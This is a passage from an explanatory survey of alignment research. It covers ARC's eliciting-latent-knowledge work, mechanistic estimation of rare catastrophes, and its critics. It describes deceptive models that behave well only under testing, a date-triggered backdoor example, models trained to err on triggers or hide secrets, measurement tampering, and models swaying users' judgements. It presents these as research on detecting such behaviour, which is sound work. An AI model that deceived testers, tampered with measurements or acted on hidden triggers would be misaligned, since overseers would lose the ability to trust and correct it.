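$$Q(R)+\lambda\,C(R),$$

where $Q$ is the reporter's loss on questions, $C$ measures its complexity and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With error-free labels the two reporters have the same $Q$, so the simpler one wins. That looks like good news for the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person sees the world, while the translator only has to find certain concepts in a model that the predictor already has.

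The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. This leaves $C(R_{\text{sim}})$ unchanged, because it depends on the human's model. But $C(R_{\text{direct}})$ depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones, and it has no obvious upper limit. If the predictor computes in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally people. Each layer makes the translator more complicated, and once $C(R_{\text{direct}})$ exceeds $C(R_{\text{sim}})$, the penalty selects the wrong reporter. Christiano and his co-authors concede that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a finite number of layers. They add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation difficult.

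Another proposal penalises inconsistency between answers. Two forecasts might have nearly identical actions and footage, except that a viewer could spot the tampering in only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering in that one and deny it in the other, which ought to make people suspicious. If training compares many randomly chosen cases, a reporter that invents its answers has to keep each one consistent with a vast number of other answers, and answering truthfully might take less computation.

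The breaker now proposes a bad reporter that tells a false story consistent with every check people can apply. The reporter must be able to find this story with little computation. ARC suspected that such a story always exists, since otherwise the checks would establish the truth by themselves. The computation needed to find it depends mainly on how people reason, so it might stay fixed as the predictor grows, while direct translation would need more. ARC called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give honest answers a real advantage.

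### What this gains and loses against experiments

Theoretical work let ARC examine many strategies in the time it would take to implement one, and consider systems that nobody can build yet. Like MIRI, Christiano and his co-authors feared that there might be no time to recover from a failure. A method that depends on people outwitting the AI could stop working soon after AI reaches human level, and experiments on weaker systems may give no warning.

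The drawback is that the game does not take into account how likely a counterexample is. A strategy that would work on every network anyone ever trains still loses if the breaker can describe one coherent exception. Surviving the game also proves little, because it only means that the players have run out of counterexamples. Many machine learning researchers told ARC that theoretical alignment work gets poor feedback and is too loosely connected to the real risks. ARC shared much of this concern but thought that its game gave enough feedback, because the players could always ask for more detail about a strategy or a counterexample.

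Whether the trade is worth it depends on what one expects real training to do. According to Christiano and his co-authors, optimists about alignment assume either that training on easy questions will in practice produce honest answers to hard ones, or that AI systems too weak to raise the problem will help people reach safety. The counterexamples don't refute either view, but experimenters can use them to decide what to look for, which they couldn't do with only a general worry about deception.

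### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and entrants could win without solving the problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered \$5,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described so far, and \$50,000 for one that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break.

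The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000 each, for a total of \$274,000. Nobody won the top prize. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also thought of, and ARC admitted it had underestimated how much they would converge. This may mean that ARC had already found most of the good ideas, or that people who had all just read the same report thought along the same lines.

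One prize-winning proposal, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter to be continuous, by penalising it if its answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. For example, a robber might attempt a series of thefts, each time putting up a screen that shows the diamond, and doing so twice as fast as the time before. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone on the ninth and safe on the tenth, so it would be penalised. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the internal state very little but changes the described world a great deal, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

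Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. ARC connected this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because that takes only small adjustments. But a predictor might develop a second, different way of forecasting alongside the first. A direct translator would then need a new component, and a human simulator for the new part could be simpler to add. The reporter could therefore be honest about some of what the predictor represents and not about the rest.

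### Experiments on language models

Other researchers looked for latent knowledge in real models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They used no labels, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the result as part of the evidence that a model often has relevant knowledge before its outputs express it reliably.

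In the vault example, the beliefs a person would hold about the diamond also obey this method's rule for negations, so the rule can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts how Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in marked contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared, so that the experimenters knew when the output was false. They then fitted linear probes, detectors that take a weighted sum of activations, and found that the middle layers often represented the right answer regardless of the model's final output. A model can therefore still represent the truth while giving a false answer, at least when experimenters have trained it to err on a simple trigger. It is harder to test whether a probe would still work on questions nobody can answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*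 (2025) identifies this as the main challenge for the approach, and reports that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* studies a problem closer to ARC's vault example, in which an AI may interfere with the measurements that determine its reward. It gives as a best guess that this is the most important and tractable class of ELK problems.

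More recent work has trained models to keep secrets and developed new ways to elicit them. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they had it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to report what the model represents. This persona is a reporter in ARC's sense, so it remains unclear which kind of reporter the training has produced. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the output and then amplifies them. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. This figure is self-reported, and identifying the wrong answers required knowing the correct ones.

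*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reuses an idea from the prize contest, apparently with little change. The model is trained under oversight of varying quality and told how good the oversight is, then asked in deployment for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. Entrants in 2022 had suggested training on human judgements numbered by how careful they were, and extrapolating to the truth. ARC objected that the simplest way for a model to do well is to model how the labelled data was produced, and that such a model will behave badly when given a number the data could never have contained. Experiments can show whether the method helps with evaluators somewhat better than those in training, but they can't test ARC's objection, which concerns the ideal evaluator, because nobody has that evaluator's labels to compare with.

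*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the problem using causal influence diagrams, which represent how an agent's decisions, its information and its environment affect one another. It proves that a training strategy won't solve ELK if it is indifferent between robustly capable agents, so rewarding capability alone does not favour the honest agent. Despite the title, the result leaves room for strategies that do distinguish between such agents. ARC had told contestants much the same in 2022, when it advised them to "open up the black box" and penalise a model's structure as well as its behaviour. The paper formalises that advice, but what to penalise remains an open problem.

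### From reporters to reasons

In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard, but by November 2022 it had a different plan.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. Across a set of cases without tampering, there should be a normal reason. If the predictor simulates physics, the reason might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The next step is to check whether the same reason explains the forecast in a new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the normal reason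 no longer explains it because the atoms did not stay in place. It would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a thief to steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

The new plan does not depend on which of two reporters is simpler or faster. All the earlier penalties had relied on some advantage of the direct translator, and the breaker kept finding worlds in which that advantage disappeared. But the new plan needs an account of what an explanation is, and ARC said that it had no adequate one. Most of its later work has tried to supply one through heuristic arguments. By October 2024, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report.

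The change also gave ARC problems that people could work on directly. A physicist who visited for two weeks in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that ELK had made sense as philosophy but was hard to translate into experiments on current models, whereas ARC's new questions were "astonishingly concrete". The test for abnormal reasons has made less progress. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, reports that the test has mostly been set aside for now and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

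When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, a commenter on his announcement asked how such explanations would keep the meaning that people intended. He answered that ARC is working for now on computations whose properties have exact definitions, and will later extend this to observable things, which are still straightforward to define. He wrote that the main "philosophically tangled" part is pointing to latent structure that has no good definition. He would like to say something like "the presence of a diamond is whatever causes these regularities in the footage". He has some thoughts about why that should work, but considers them far from a complete account. ARC hasn't spent much time on the question lately because he expects finding explanations at all to be harder.

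## ARC's heuristic arguments and estimation without sampling

ARC needed an account of reasons that a computer could use to test whether a model produced a good result for the normal reason. Its candidate is the heuristic argument, a quantitative estimate that rests on explicit but unproved assumptions and can be revised. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for general rules for such arguments. They started from the presumption that quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that connects them.

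Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If whether $n$ is prime had no bearing on whether $n+2$ is, about one $n$ in $20.7^2\approx 429$ would begin a pair. But when $n$ is odd, $n+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. And when $n$ is not a multiple of 3, $n+2$ is a multiple of 3 half the time, rather than the third of the time that the first estimate assumed, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Correcting for every prime in this way multiplies the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives one pair for every 325 numbers. Actual counts agree closely, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

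Logicians have exact rules for proofs, but nobody has comparable rules for heuristic arguments. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. By the time he left, ARC had set that general project aside for work more directly relevant to neural networks.

### Two ways to estimate an average

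Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a mechanistic estimate, which comes from the network's weights and doesn't assume that unseen outputs resemble the sampled ones. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Michael Winer illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating the average of the Liouville function $\lambda(i)$ over the whole numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$, or about a billion. The function is $+1$ when $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ when it has an odd number. For example, $12=2\cdot2\cdot3$ has three prime factors, so $\lambda(12)=-1$.

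Suppose there is time to work out $\lambda$ for a set $A$ of $m$ randomly chosen numbers. The two estimates are:

$$\hat S_{\text{sampling}}=\frac1m\sum_{i\in A}\lambda(i)\qquad\qquad \hat S_{\text{mechanistic}}=\frac1{2^{30}}\sum_{i\in A}\lambda(i)$$

The mechanistic estimator treats $\lambda$ as $+1$ about half the time and its values at different numbers as unrelated, so its estimate before any checking is zero. Suppose 520 of 1,000 numbers turn out to have an even count and 480 an odd one. The sampling estimate is then 0.04, because sampling extends the same proportional surplus to all the unchecked numbers. The mechanistic estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004, because it adds up the known values and counts each unchecked one as zero.

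If the presumptions are right, the true average is typically about $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much without anyone checking a single number. Sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03. Matching the mechanistic estimate would take about a billion samples, as many as there are numbers in the range.

All of this depends on the presumptions. Mathematicians have proved that the two values balance out in the long run, but they haven't proved that different values are independent, and a hidden pattern could make the mechanistic estimate badly wrong. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a starker example. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a program with $n$-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the program returns 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, and a mechanistic estimator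 would estimate it at $100/2^n$. If the program always returns 1, the sampler is right. ARC holds that a short explanation of this fact must then exist, and that the estimator should not output 1 until it is given that explanation.

A deceptive model may behave well in tests because it is being tested, and its results are then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This is the reason for a ban on generalising from samples that would be perverse for an ordinary program. Winer extends the ban to a model's parts. If two neurons are active together on a hundred inputs, the estimator may not treat this as evidence that they usually are. It may still choose at random which parts to examine closely, as long as it infers nothing about the parts it skips.

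ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, said that ARC's researchers can tell with some confidence in most cases whether something is mechanistic, but can't yet define the term in a way that lets other people check their judgments.

### From coincidences to a conjecture

When a mechanistic estimate fails badly, ARC expects to find a reason. The no-coincidence principle, named by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is the general belief that surprising mathematical facts have explanations. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs in one of $8!=40{,}320$ ways, so a circuit that looks random but returns every input unchanged may do so by luck. With ten bits, there are far too many possible arrangements for luck to be plausible, and one would look for a structural reason, perhaps that the second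 half of the circuit undoes the first.

Matolcsi finds the principle plausible but doubts it, at least in the strong form ARC wants, in which the explanation is not much longer than the fact. His most troublesome example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but researchers at ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and couldn't find one. ARC therefore has to hold either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi called this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

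The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's attempt to turn the belief into a target for research. Roughly, it claims that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as random sampling for the same computation. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be an explanation of its structure, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$ itself. Given a question $c$, chosen at random, the estimator $\mathbb G$ has to estimate the network's average output over random inputs $x$. It may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

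$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The question is random because, if the estimator only ever had to give one number, $\pi$ could contain that number. People don't need to be able to understand $\pi$, which might be as large and baffling as the network, but ARC wants an algorithm that can use it.

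ARC explains why this might be true with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A naive argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that a sampler could detect with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps different parts of the circuit are correlated because they use the same inputs, in which case $\pi$ can describe the correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, with no further explanation. If $\pi$ specifies which bits matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with far less work than the sampler.

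If there is only time to check 512 combinations, the mechanistic estimator does only slightly better than sampling. This is why the conjecture is only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better than it on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure.

The MSP guarantees that a suitable $\pi$ exists, but a developer also needs to find it. A second version therefore adds an explaining algorithm that follows the network's training and builds $\pi$ as it goes, taking at most a constant factor longer than the training. This version is much riskier, because even if every network has an explanation, finding it might take vastly longer than training the network. Christiano is confident that explanations exist but thinks it less likely than not that they can be found that quickly.

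### Why rare disasters call for this

A few thousand samples are usually enough to estimate an ordinary average, but ARC is interested in catastrophes too rare to turn up in a test. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output over a range of inputs is the probability of catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower that probability.

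In ARC's simplest example, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold at once. Each has odds of one in a million. If they are independent, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18},$$

and a sampler would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one case. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about a million runs, or three million in all, and multiply the results.

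Multiplying the three probabilities reduces the sampling needed only because the conditions are known to be independent. If all three had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the product would be too small by a factor of a trillion. A safety estimate of this kind is only as reliable as the argument that no such common cause exists, so ARC wants to derive the independence from the network's structure.

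Even a probability of $10^{-18}$ can matter, because the odds can change completely when circumstances do. Hilton imagines a model that checks the date in every document it receives and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could send it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice a mistake, such as an implausible president. With a good estimator, the testers could randomise the president's name and the other details they were unsure of, rather than produce a convincing forgery. If the network contained three detectors that together set off the bad behaviour, the estimator could reveal the danger even if no test article triggered all three.

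An audience member asked Hilton why a probability measured on one range of inputs should be informative about another. He replied that testers still have to come up with plausible situations, as in any adversarial training, but no longer have to find the exact input that triggers the failure. They also need a good detector. A model smarter than the detector could produce a catastrophic output that the detector classifies as harmless, and a perfect estimate of the detector's output would not reveal it.

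### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every result, usually $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is its width $n$.

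The method passes a description of how each layer's values are distributed from layer to layer, instead of passing samples. It uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution's shape. The first is the mean, and the second gives the variances and the covariances between neurons. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth roughly measures how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), every cumulant after the second is zero.

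1. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. The matrix step turns the means $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\top}$, where $W$ is the weight matrix. Cumulants of order $k$ pick up $k$ copies of $W$.
3. The activation step works out how the ReLU changes the cumulants. To do this, the algorithm writes the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family that is easy to average over a Gaussian.
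4. An exact description would need infinitely many cumulants, so the algorithm keeps those up to some order $K$ and drops nearly all the rest.
5. The algorithm repeats the matrix and activation steps for each layer and finally reads off the means at the output.

A network with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, is small enough to follow by hand. Let the first layer compute

$$Z_1=0.6X_1+0.8X_2,\qquad Z_2=0.8X_1-0.6X_2.$$

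Both have mean 0 and variance $0.36+0.64=1$, and their covariance is $0.48-0.48=0$. For a Gaussian neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the average is $\varphi(0)\approx0.399$. The variance after the ReLU is $0.5-0.399^2\approx0.341$. Up to here the calculation is exact.

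Now suppose a neuron in the second layer computes $Z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_2)$. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $2\times0.341=0.682$, so its standard deviation is 0.826. But $Z_3$ isn't Gaussian, because a quarter of the time both terms are zero and $Z_3$ is exactly zero. With $K=2$ the algorithm treats $Z_3$ as Gaussian and estimates the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_3)$ as $0.826\times0.399\approx0.329$. The true value is 0.282. A first correction that uses the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

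That is still a poor estimate, because $Z_3$ combines only two neurons. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and the dropped cumulants matter much less. Wu and colleagues find that the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$.

Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance does not, so cutting off the sum in the obvious way leaves an error that persists however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues treat the variance terms separately and, when $K$ is odd, also keep one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, increasing the width no longer reduced the error.

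### What it achieves on random networks

One run through a network of fixed depth takes about $n^2$ operations, and a sampler needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to get a typical error of $\varepsilon$, so it takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm matches this on average over random weights. A second version stores the higher cumulants more compactly and takes only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations when $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $1/n^2$ or less. The proofs assume that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes the ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they can extend the proofs, and they ran their main experiments on ReLU networks.

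At a width of 256, their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, they were mostly 10 to 100 times as efficient, and sometimes more. With eight, the most elaborate setting did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth at $K=4$ could then multiply the squared error by 16. More width would offset this, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit.

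These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in actual running time is less clear, because the current code spends most of its time on minor operations that hardly affect the count. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

The results on rare events bear most directly on safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the network's average output became a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its relative error was still below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event, and guessing zero would be more accurate. The algorithm outperformed every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

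ARC's approach had done less well in earlier experiments on language models. Hilton and Gabriel Wu used small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one to four layers. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model's top prediction was some arbitrary word, such as "tree". These events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method had a budget of about 100,000 runs. Importance sampling performed best. It draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event, then corrects for the overrepresentation. ARC's best method that used the model's internals came second, ahead of plain sampling.

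That method was only barely mechanistic. It ran the model on samples, split the numbers in the final layer into two parts, and recombined every first part with every second part as though the two parts were independent. This in effect turned $N$ samples into $N^2$, and a sorting trick kept the computation manageable. ARC learned little from it about methods that use the whole network. Hilton took the result as a reason to go back to simpler networks and look for the best possible algorithms there, which led to the work on random MLPs.

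ARC then invited outsiders to work on the depth problem. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, contestants are given random networks with eight hidden layers and a width of 256, on which ARC's own methods do poorly. AIcrowd's example configuration allows about 34 billion operations per network, enough for roughly 32,000 ordinary runs. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so the contest also tests whether the best algorithms will avoid sampling altogether, as ARC expects.

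The contest closed to final entries on 19 September 2026, offering \$80,000 for the best scores and \$20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. Results were due on 1 October, but ARC's index of its posts includes the launch and no results, so the contest has not yet shown whether any method can beat sampling at that depth.

### Trained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no structure to explain. ARC chose random networks as a first step for that reason, so success with them is little evidence about the harder half of the MSP. Wu and colleagues used their estimator to train one small network to imitate another, repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimator gets worse as the weights become less random.

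ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard trained networks are to analyze. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The networks that ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

A network with 10 weights is enough for a list of two numbers. It gets about one list in 13,000 wrong, and ARC's researchers can derive that rate from the weights. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into wedges, and in each wedge its output depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In two wedges the weights differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, and nearly all the errors come from that mismatch.

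ARC counts bits of surprise to decide whether such an account is complete. If a weight was equally likely to have either sign, checking that it has the right one adds one bit. The explanation of the 10-weight network contains about 40 bits, 22 of them from the near-equality in the two wedges. ARC compares this total with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. The two plausibly match, so ARC thinks it has explained everything that training put there. A list of every case would also predict the network's behaviour, but for a deep network it would contain far more bits of surprise than training could have supplied.

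ARC believes it more or less understands the 32-weight version for lists of three, which is 98.5% accurate. It hasn't reached that level of understanding for the 432-weight version, which handles lists of ten. Its researchers found neurons in the larger network that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one entry left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to anything in the handmade one, and the small errors in the analysis add up. ARC hasn't been able to turn these insights into a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

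ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Language models with billions of weights easily do the same task. The smaller analyses were also done by hand, so they can't show that an automatic method would find the structure. In 2026 Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone and that ARC couldn't yet do it.

### The rest of the plan

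ARC hopes one day to monitor a powerful model's training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and turn the record into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would predict how often the model would do something catastrophic, and developers would train the model to lower the predicted rate. Some parts of this plan have advanced much further than others.

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
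|---|---|
| Estimates for random networks | Shown for wide networks of modest depth |
| Estimates for trained networks | Partly shown, for very small networks |
| Turning learned structure into advice | Missing |
| Inputs from the real world | Partly shown, for simple distributions |
| A target to align the model to | Missing |
| Anomaly detection, which is optional | Missing |

Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure into advice. His best guess is that the advice should work like data compression. AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games, has an enormous number of weights, but a short program could in principle regenerate them from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That program would take far too long to run, so Winer suggests supplementing it with a series of longer programs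 that run faster. Together, the programs might reveal the network's structure.

ARC wants to watch training because inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If weights could obscure a network's workings that well, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched the structure form would have a better chance. The need to watch training makes the plan harder to put into practice, because companies often build new products on a network they trained earlier. Matolcsi thinks ARC's methods might be useless in that case unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

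Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help, so ARC is willing to learn about real-world inputs from samples. Winer argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nobody has shaped the world's data that way. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 1, and the task is to estimate the average of $x^2$ from $T$ samples. Averaging the squares gives a squared error of $6/T$. Using the samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the average of $x^2$ from the bell curve's formula, reduces the error to about $4/T$. The gain is modest, and real conversations don't follow a bell curve. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem but now knows what questions to ask.

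He thinks the target is the most neglected part. ARC would need a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, but no concise set of rules captures what people value. One idea is to defer to what the user would later judge to be good. But a model could then score well by influencing the user's judgement, so the function has to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

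Mechanistic anomaly detection would deal with such cases by checking whether a good result came about for the usual reasons, as in the vault with the fake diamond. Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but he can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. A practical version would also have to avoid false alarms. A model might solve a new problem honestly but for a reason that never came up in training, and the detector would have to distinguish this from a theft. Hilton counts false alarms among the objections that worry him most.

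### Matolcsi's objections

By the time Matolcsi left ARC, he no longer thought its full plan could work. In 2025, with ARC's support, he published a series of essays on the obstacles. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, and an explanation of the model should just accept this. But an explanation that can accept such regularities might also accept that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and so miss the deception ARC wants to find.

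ARC's plan at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what mattered most. Matolcsi didn't see how to define such a reward. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for connecting facts could use up its budget finding Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything related to deception.

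Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had abandoned that plan. For a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing against a known opponent, ARC now intends to explain everything, so it would no longer have to decide which facts deserve an explanation. ARC should be able to derive how much a model's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. The explanation would be about as large as the network. It would leave out details that have no structure, and the estimator would handle those by computing for longer.

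Regularities would then come only from data about the outside world, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that explain it. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so Christiano argues that no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the world.

This is a better answer to where to draw the line than ARC had in 2025. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the task larger, because the explanation must now cover everything the model has learned. ARC's understanding of trained networks stops somewhere between 32 and 432 weights, and a frontier model may have a trillion. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

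Another objection is that if an AI system uses a search engine or asks people for help, an explanation of its success has to include why those work. ARC used to answer that the explanation only needs to contain as much as the model knows. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining what actually happens rather than what the model believes. Christiano's answer is to learn the necessary facts from data, such as that a calculator returns correct results, and to aim for roughly the facts the model itself has learned. He admits this part has had less attention.

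Matolcsi also pointed out that people often explain events by someone's purpose. A shopper expects food on the shelves because competent staff have the job of putting it there. By the same reasoning, the vault's camera would show a diamond because a competent AI wants it to. This explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. The difficulty gets worse if the AI hands the job to another AI. Christiano agrees that people would then be unsure whether the second AI was aligned, and that the first AI would be unsure too. ARC can offer its methods for checking the new system, but it doesn't promise that an aligned AI will build only aligned successors.

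Hilton had defended the agenda in 2025 on the narrower grounds that a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. After further discussion, he accepted Matolcsi's point that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, because the models that matter learn from real-world data. He still preferred to work out what an explanation is first. Christiano expects that if ARC fails, it will probably already fail on networks in fully specified settings, such as a Python interpreter, where there are no empirical regularities that could explain the failure.

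## Singular learning theory at Timaeus

ARC tries to predict what a given network will do, while Timaeus asks why training produced that network when many others would have scored just as well. Timaeus argues that the training data determine the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights, and that the shape of this surface influences the path training takes. In this account, the path determines which algorithms form inside the network, and those algorithms determine how it behaves in situations that training didn't cover. Someone who understood every step could notice a dangerous structure as it formed, or choose data that would lead to a safer one.

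Timaeus points out that developers already try to control behaviour through data, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing what internal structure the model will develop in response. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) uses the sceptics' own example, the steam engine, to argue for theory, on the grounds that people needed a science of steam to prevent disasters.

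### Why counting parameters fails

Textbook statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions, and that any small change in the parameters has a measurable effect. Statisticians call such a model regular. Near the best setting, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and half the number of parameters is a reasonable measure of the model's complexity.

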